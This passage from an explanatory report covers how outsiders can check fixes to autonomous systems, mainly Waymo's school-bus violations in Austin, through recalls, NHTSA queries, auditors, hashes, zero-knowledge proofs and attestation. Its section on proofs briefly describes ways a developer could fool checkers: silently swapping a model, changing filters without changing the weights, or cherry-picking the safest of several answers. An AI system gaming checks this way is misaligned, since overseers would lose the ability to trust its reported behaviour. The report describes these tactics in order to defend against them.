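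| Design changes since March 2020, and those due within 120 days | What else changed, and when to retest | Dates of relevant updates, past and planned |
| The process for grounding cars or restricting where they drive | What would make the company pause | The same |

A regulator that records how each report arrived can estimate how many violations nobody noticed. Suppose Waymo's monitoring found 12 violations in one district and the bus cameras found 15, with nine on both lists. The cameras caught nine of Waymo's 12, or 75%. If they catch 75% of all violations, the true total is about 20. The two lists contain 18 different violations, so probably about two appear on neither list. The estimate will be too low if the same violations are hard for both to detect, such as those where the stop arm has only begun to extend.

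The question about tests matters because Waymo's recall report mentions only "successful validation" before the November update, which could mean tests with anywhere from 50 to 50,000 simulated buses.

The request covers only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system. Outsiders shouldn't copy that limit, because the company also has a sixth generation and a parent at a bus stop can't be expected to know which one a passing car uses.

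NHTSA gave Waymo about seven weeks, until 20 January 2026, to reply. It can seek fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day for a late or incomplete answer, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A school district can't seek these fines if its own letter goes unanswered, but it can ask for the items in the last column and forward any unanswered questions to the regulator, which may not have thought of them.

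The public may not see a company's answer even when NHTSA compels it. Companies can ask for confidential treatment, but they must also submit a redacted version, which is the one to look for. A few outsiders can learn more as parties to an NTSB investigation. The Austin district is a party to one, which gives it access to facts it could not otherwise get. But parties generally need the NTSB's permission to release what they learn, so the district may know more than it can tell parents.

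### Why the school district got no recall notice

US recall rules require a manufacturer to notify owners and dealers, which makes sense for an ordinary car because the owner is usually the person most at risk and has to bring it in for repair. Waymo owns its whole fleet, and its school bus recall report states that "there is no need for notifications to owners, dealers or distributors". Its 2026 reports on flooded roads and construction zones contain similar statements. This seems to be a correct reading of the rules, but it left the Austin district with no right to notice of a defect that its own cameras had recorded.

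The reports are public, but a district needs to check for later versions. In its first report on construction zones, dated 17 June 2026, Waymo promised only improved performance and "additional operational protocols". The amended report of 2 July lists the company's changes, including better recognition of construction zones and lower speeds when a car detects that it may be in one. An affected third party can ask in its first letter for every report and amendment, though the company doesn't have to agree.

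NHTSA also checks recall paperwork. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), it told Waymo to file an amended flood report because the original didn't describe the final remedy. It also reminded the company to submit eight quarterly status reports and then three annual ones, which mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. A fleet owner that updates its cars remotely can reach 100% before it files the recall, as Waymo did in its school bus recall, so the figure is of little use to a school district.

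### How a recall query works

NHTSA opens a recall query to review a remedy that a company has already announced, typically because incidents have continued in repaired vehicles. It then gathers records and can test vehicles itself. If the agency decides the remedy was inadequate, it can press the company to issue another recall or widen the first, as Bot Mutiny notes. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall through a formal process. It can also close the query without asking the company for anything.

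Tesla's driver assistance system, Autopilot, is the best-known earlier example. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The recall followed an investigation that, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), was meant to include extensive crash analysis, human factors analysis and vehicle evaluations. Tesla's remedy was a software update.

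In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether that remedy was adequate, because some updated cars had crashed and the agency's own early tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Owners also had to switch on part of the remedy themselves, and drivers could easily reverse that part. The query was still open more than a year later, so Austin may have to wait a long time for a finding about its buses.

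NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled Teslas, or 98.8%, had received the remedy by January 2026, but this completion rate does not measure whether the remedy works.

NHTSA closed two other Tesla investigations in 2026 after software updates. The one closed in June concerned loss of power steering, and Tesla had by then recalled about 376,000 cars and sent them a software fix (Quartz, 2026). The one closed in April concerned a feature that lets users move their cars remotely. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency knew of about 100 crashes but no injuries or deaths, and that most of the incidents happened at low speed and caused minor damage. The remote driving case should worry the Austin district because it suggests that NHTSA may end an investigation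 partly because the harm so far has been slight. None of the school bus violations is known to have injured a child either, but a future violation could injure or kill one.

A third party that disagrees with NHTSA can petition it to hold a hearing on whether a manufacturer has met its duty to remedy a defect. NHTSA can refuse, but if it holds a hearing, any interested person may present evidence. It must order further action if it decides the manufacturer has not met this duty. Citations dated after the update would be suitable evidence.

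### What the FDA means by an effectiveness check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses "effectiveness checks" in recalls of food, drugs and medical devices. The name promises more than the checks deliver. The company contacts the shops, hospitals and other businesses that received the product and finds out whether they got the recall notice and acted on it. The FDA can also carry out checks of its own. The recall plan sets how many recipients to contact:

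| Level | Share of recipients checked |
|---|---|
| A | All |
| B | More than 10%, but not all |
| C | 10% |
| D | 2% |
| E | None |

These checks show whether a recall reached people, but not whether the repaired product is safe. Separate FDA quality rules require medical device makers to verify that a corrective action works and doesn't make the device worse. AI developers need to check both that a fix reached people and that it works without making the system worse.

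Checking recipients matters most when the developer and the deployer are different organisations. Suppose a developer corrects its software for writing up appointments, but 20 of the 200 hospitals that use it are still running the old version. A random check of 2%, or four hospitals, has about a 65% chance of missing all 20. A check of 10%, or 20 hospitals, has an 11% chance of missing them all. For a serious error, the developer should therefore contact every hospital. A patients' group could ask what share of hospitals the developer checked, even if the group can't run a check itself.

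### Waymo's interim restrictions in 2026

An interim restriction limits where, when or how a system operates until a fix is shown to work. The Austin district asked for one in November 2025, and Waymo refused. In 2026 the company restricted its cars for other problems, sometimes within hours.

| Problem | Restriction | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| School buses in Austin, 2025 | None | – |
| Flooded roads, 20 April | No driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads | Final remedy still in development in May |
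| Construction zones in Phoenix, April | Limits on freeway driving | Changes to how Waymo handled planned closures |
| Construction zones in the Bay Area, May | Limits on freeway driving | Software update; driving resumed from 25 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | No driverless freeway driving, in California by order and elsewhere by choice | Remedy still in development on 30 November |

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and kept driving at reduced speed. Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, without waiting to find out how often this happened. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later (NHTSA published the company's chronology).

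The company may have treated school buses differently because of cost. The district's proposed hours totalled eight hours and ten minutes a day and included both rush hours, whereas floods are rare. A flood can also wreck the company's own car. In November an outside authority could also impose the restriction, but no one in Austin could.

The freeway restrictions did not prevent later incidents. Waymo had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Rivers reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's ban took effect on 11 November. A spokesperson for the state's DMV said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". In one of them, a car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol vehicles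 slow the traffic behind them.

On 19 November Waymo filed the two recalls that Rivers described on 30 November. One is for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. The other concerns manual traffic control, and followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the update for manual traffic control on 6 November, before filing the recall. Each recall appears to cover Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

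A road worker would see little difference between a robotaxi in a closed lane in November and one in a construction zone in May. Waymo issued a new recall for the November behaviour. That may be right if the cause is new, but anyone who followed only the old recall number would see a completed remedy.

California's ban ends when Waymo has demonstrated effective corrective action, which puts the burden of proof on the company. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that it has given no timetable. This condition is better than a fixed end date, but "reliably" still needs to be defined by a numerical threshold.

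### Should a developer pause while it works on a fix?

The best argument for pausing is that a restriction works whatever caused the failure. Waymo's November 2025 update dealt with a software conflict and didn't prevent the remote assistant's mistake in January. Keeping the cars away from school buses would have prevented both problems. A restriction can also start the same day, while a repair takes weeks.

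Pausing also gives the company a reason to hurry. Austin's tickets cost $300 each, so the 25 the district had issued by early March came to $7,500. Losing both rush hours would cost a robotaxi company much more.

Pausing a system can also do harm if its replacement is less safe. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Suppose its Austin cars drive 40,000 miles a week during the district's bus hours (an invented figure), and a pause sends all those riders to human drivers. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so if Waymo's 95% also applies to deaths, the pause would cause one extra death about every 2,200 weeks. Human drivers cause roughly one death per 12 million illegal passes. At that rate, 1.5 illegal passes a week would cause one death about every eight million weeks. A robotaxi's illegal pass would have to be more than 3,000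 times as dangerous as a human driver's for the pause to save lives on balance.

This calculation relies on Waymo's own safety claim. It leaves out injuries, riders who would take a bus or stay at home, and the possibility that an unexplained fault will cause something worse than it has so far. But these corrections would have to be very large to reverse the result, so the district's request was probably too broad.

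Waymo could still have imposed a narrow restriction instead of doing nothing. It could have kept its cars off streets where a bus was due in the next few minutes, or made each car wait for a stopped bus to drive away, however its software or a remote assistant interpreted the signals. Waymo would have lost few trips under either rule. The waiting rule might occasionally have blocked traffic behind a parked bus, but that seems a minor drawback. A narrow restriction is usually the best choice when the harm could be severe and the cause is uncertain.

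Companies might also become less open about problems if every disclosure led to a pause. This is a reasonable worry for voluntary reports, and another reason to keep restrictions narrow. It matters less when outsiders have already documented the behaviour, as they had in Austin.

A clean record during a pause doesn't show whether the fix works, because cars that never meet a school bus have no chance to pass one. The company has to collect that evidence elsewhere, for example on a closed course or with a trained driver at the wheel. Potter reports that Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained drivers. The company can then lift the restriction in stages, starting with a few cars or streets, and stop if the behaviour returns.

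### Independent auditors

A company may refuse to give a school its logs but agree to show them to an auditor who keeps them confidential. Regulation shows signs of a similar approach. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes draft state rules that would require companies to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The DMV could consult outside experts when reviewing it.

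How much an auditor can establish depends on access. An auditor who can only ask questions can do little more than a well-organised school can. An auditor with logs can count the encounters that went well as well as those that went badly. An auditor with both the old and new versions of the system can run them on the same recorded scenes. For a school bus fix, this would mean replaying the sensor data from each violation and from a few thousand ordinary stops, then comparing what the two versions do. Replays are limited because the recorded traffic can't react if the new version behaves differently.

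The public still has to trust that the company gave the auditor complete logs and the version it actually uses. The auditor can test this by comparing the logs with a sample that the company doesn't control, such as the district's footage. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient, so it is better if a regulator or the affected party chooses the auditor, even if the developer pays. The published result should give the question, the number of cases and the failures, not just a statement that the remedy was satisfactory.

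### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file.

The school in Leeds could use one today. Before Pico's developer announces its fix, the school would put its held-out questions in a file, add a long random string, and publish the file's fingerprint. The random string prevents anyone from using the fingerprint to confirm a guess at the questions. After the test, the school would publish the file, and anyone could recalculate the fingerprint to check that the school did not pick harder questions after seeing the fix.

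A developer can go further with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. For a model, it works like this:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the repaired model's weights.
2. The checker sends the held-out questions.
3. The developer returns each answer with a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it.
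4. The checker's computer verifies the proofs without ever seeing the weights.

If ordinary users later receive proofs with the same fingerprint, they know that the developer has not quietly swapped the model. Statistical tests of a model's answers can only indicate that a swap is more or less likely.

The proof doesn't show whether an answer is true or safe. Pico could wrongly tell a parent that the kitchen is nut-free, and the proof would still be valid. The fingerprint also has to cover the standing instructions, the filters and any web pages the model reads, or the developer could change the behaviour without changing the weights. If answers vary at random, the random numbers need fixing in advance too. Otherwise the developer could generate ten answers and return the safest. Proofs for large models have also needed far more computing than the answers, so for now they suit occasional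 audits better than everyday use.

A cheaper option is attestation, in which a secure chip signs a statement identifying the software it is running. A robotaxi could use this to show which version it was running when it passed a bus. People would have to trust the chip's maker and the security of its keys.

| Method | What it can establish | What people still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
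| An outsider's own test or count | What happened in those cases | That other cases are similar |
| Regulator's information request | What the company's records contain | That the records are complete |
| Auditor with logs and both versions | How the fix changed behaviour on many cases | The auditor, and the company's choice of data |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a particular model gave an answer | That the test was a good one and covered the whole system |
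| Attestation | Which software a device was running | The chip and its maker |

None of the last three would have explained the January violation in Austin without the remote assistant's records.

### Closing a report

A developer usually closes a report when it has released a change. The reporter should keep a separate file and close it only when someone has checked the behaviour. Ideally, both sides agree on the procedure before the fix arrives:

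1. **Keep the original definition.** The case covers the behaviour in the first report, whatever its cause turns out to be.
2. **Agree on a test.** It should include the reported case, held-out cases and harmless controls, with a pass mark for each.
3. **Set an observation period.** It starts when every unit has the fix and the interim restriction has ended, at least in the area under observation.
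4. **Name a checker.** This should be a person or body other than the developer, with access to the count of encounters. The parties should also agree on who pays.
5. **Write a closing note.** It records the version, the results, what nobody tested, and who will look again and when.

For Austin, the district's police could count violations and an auditor could confirm Waymo's count of encounters. If there were 300 encounters a week, a figure invented for illustration, it would take ten school weeks to reach 3,000 without a violation. That would show that the failure rate was below about 0.1%. Waymo would follow the waiting rule until its cars had passed a test on a closed course, then drop it for the observation period.

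The freeway case shows the risk of closing a case too early. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and the incidents in its November recall began in October. If there were none in between, a three-month observation period would have ended in September without an incident. A longer period would have helped, and so would a rule that reopened the case automatically.

### What should reopen a report

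| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The behaviour happens again, from any cause | Reopen the case and restore the interim restriction until the cause is known |
| The developer changes a related part of the system | Repeat the test before the update reaches everyone |
| The developer changes the guidance for human assistants | Test the assistants with recorded scenes |
| The system moves to a new city, vehicle, language or product | Test it there, and start a new observation period |
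| Use grows sharply | Recalculate how many failures the old rate would now produce |
| The count turns out to be incomplete | Correct it, and extend the observation period if necessary |
| The developer removes a filter or operating limit | Treat the behaviour as unfixed until it passes the test without that protection |

"Related" in the second row needs a broad meaning, because the software release that started the Austin violations had no obvious connection with school buses. It changed how Waymo's cars predict other road users' behaviour. A developer can cover such releases by running the tests for closed reports on every release. It already has the test cases, and software companies routinely do the same for ordinary bugs.

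If the standard allows occasional failures, restoring the restriction after a single violation may seem harsh, so the parties can agree on a higher trigger, such as two violations in 3,000 encounters. Where the case concerns a child at a bus stop, one violation is a reasonable trigger, provided that the restriction is narrow and the checker can lift it quickly once the cause is clear.
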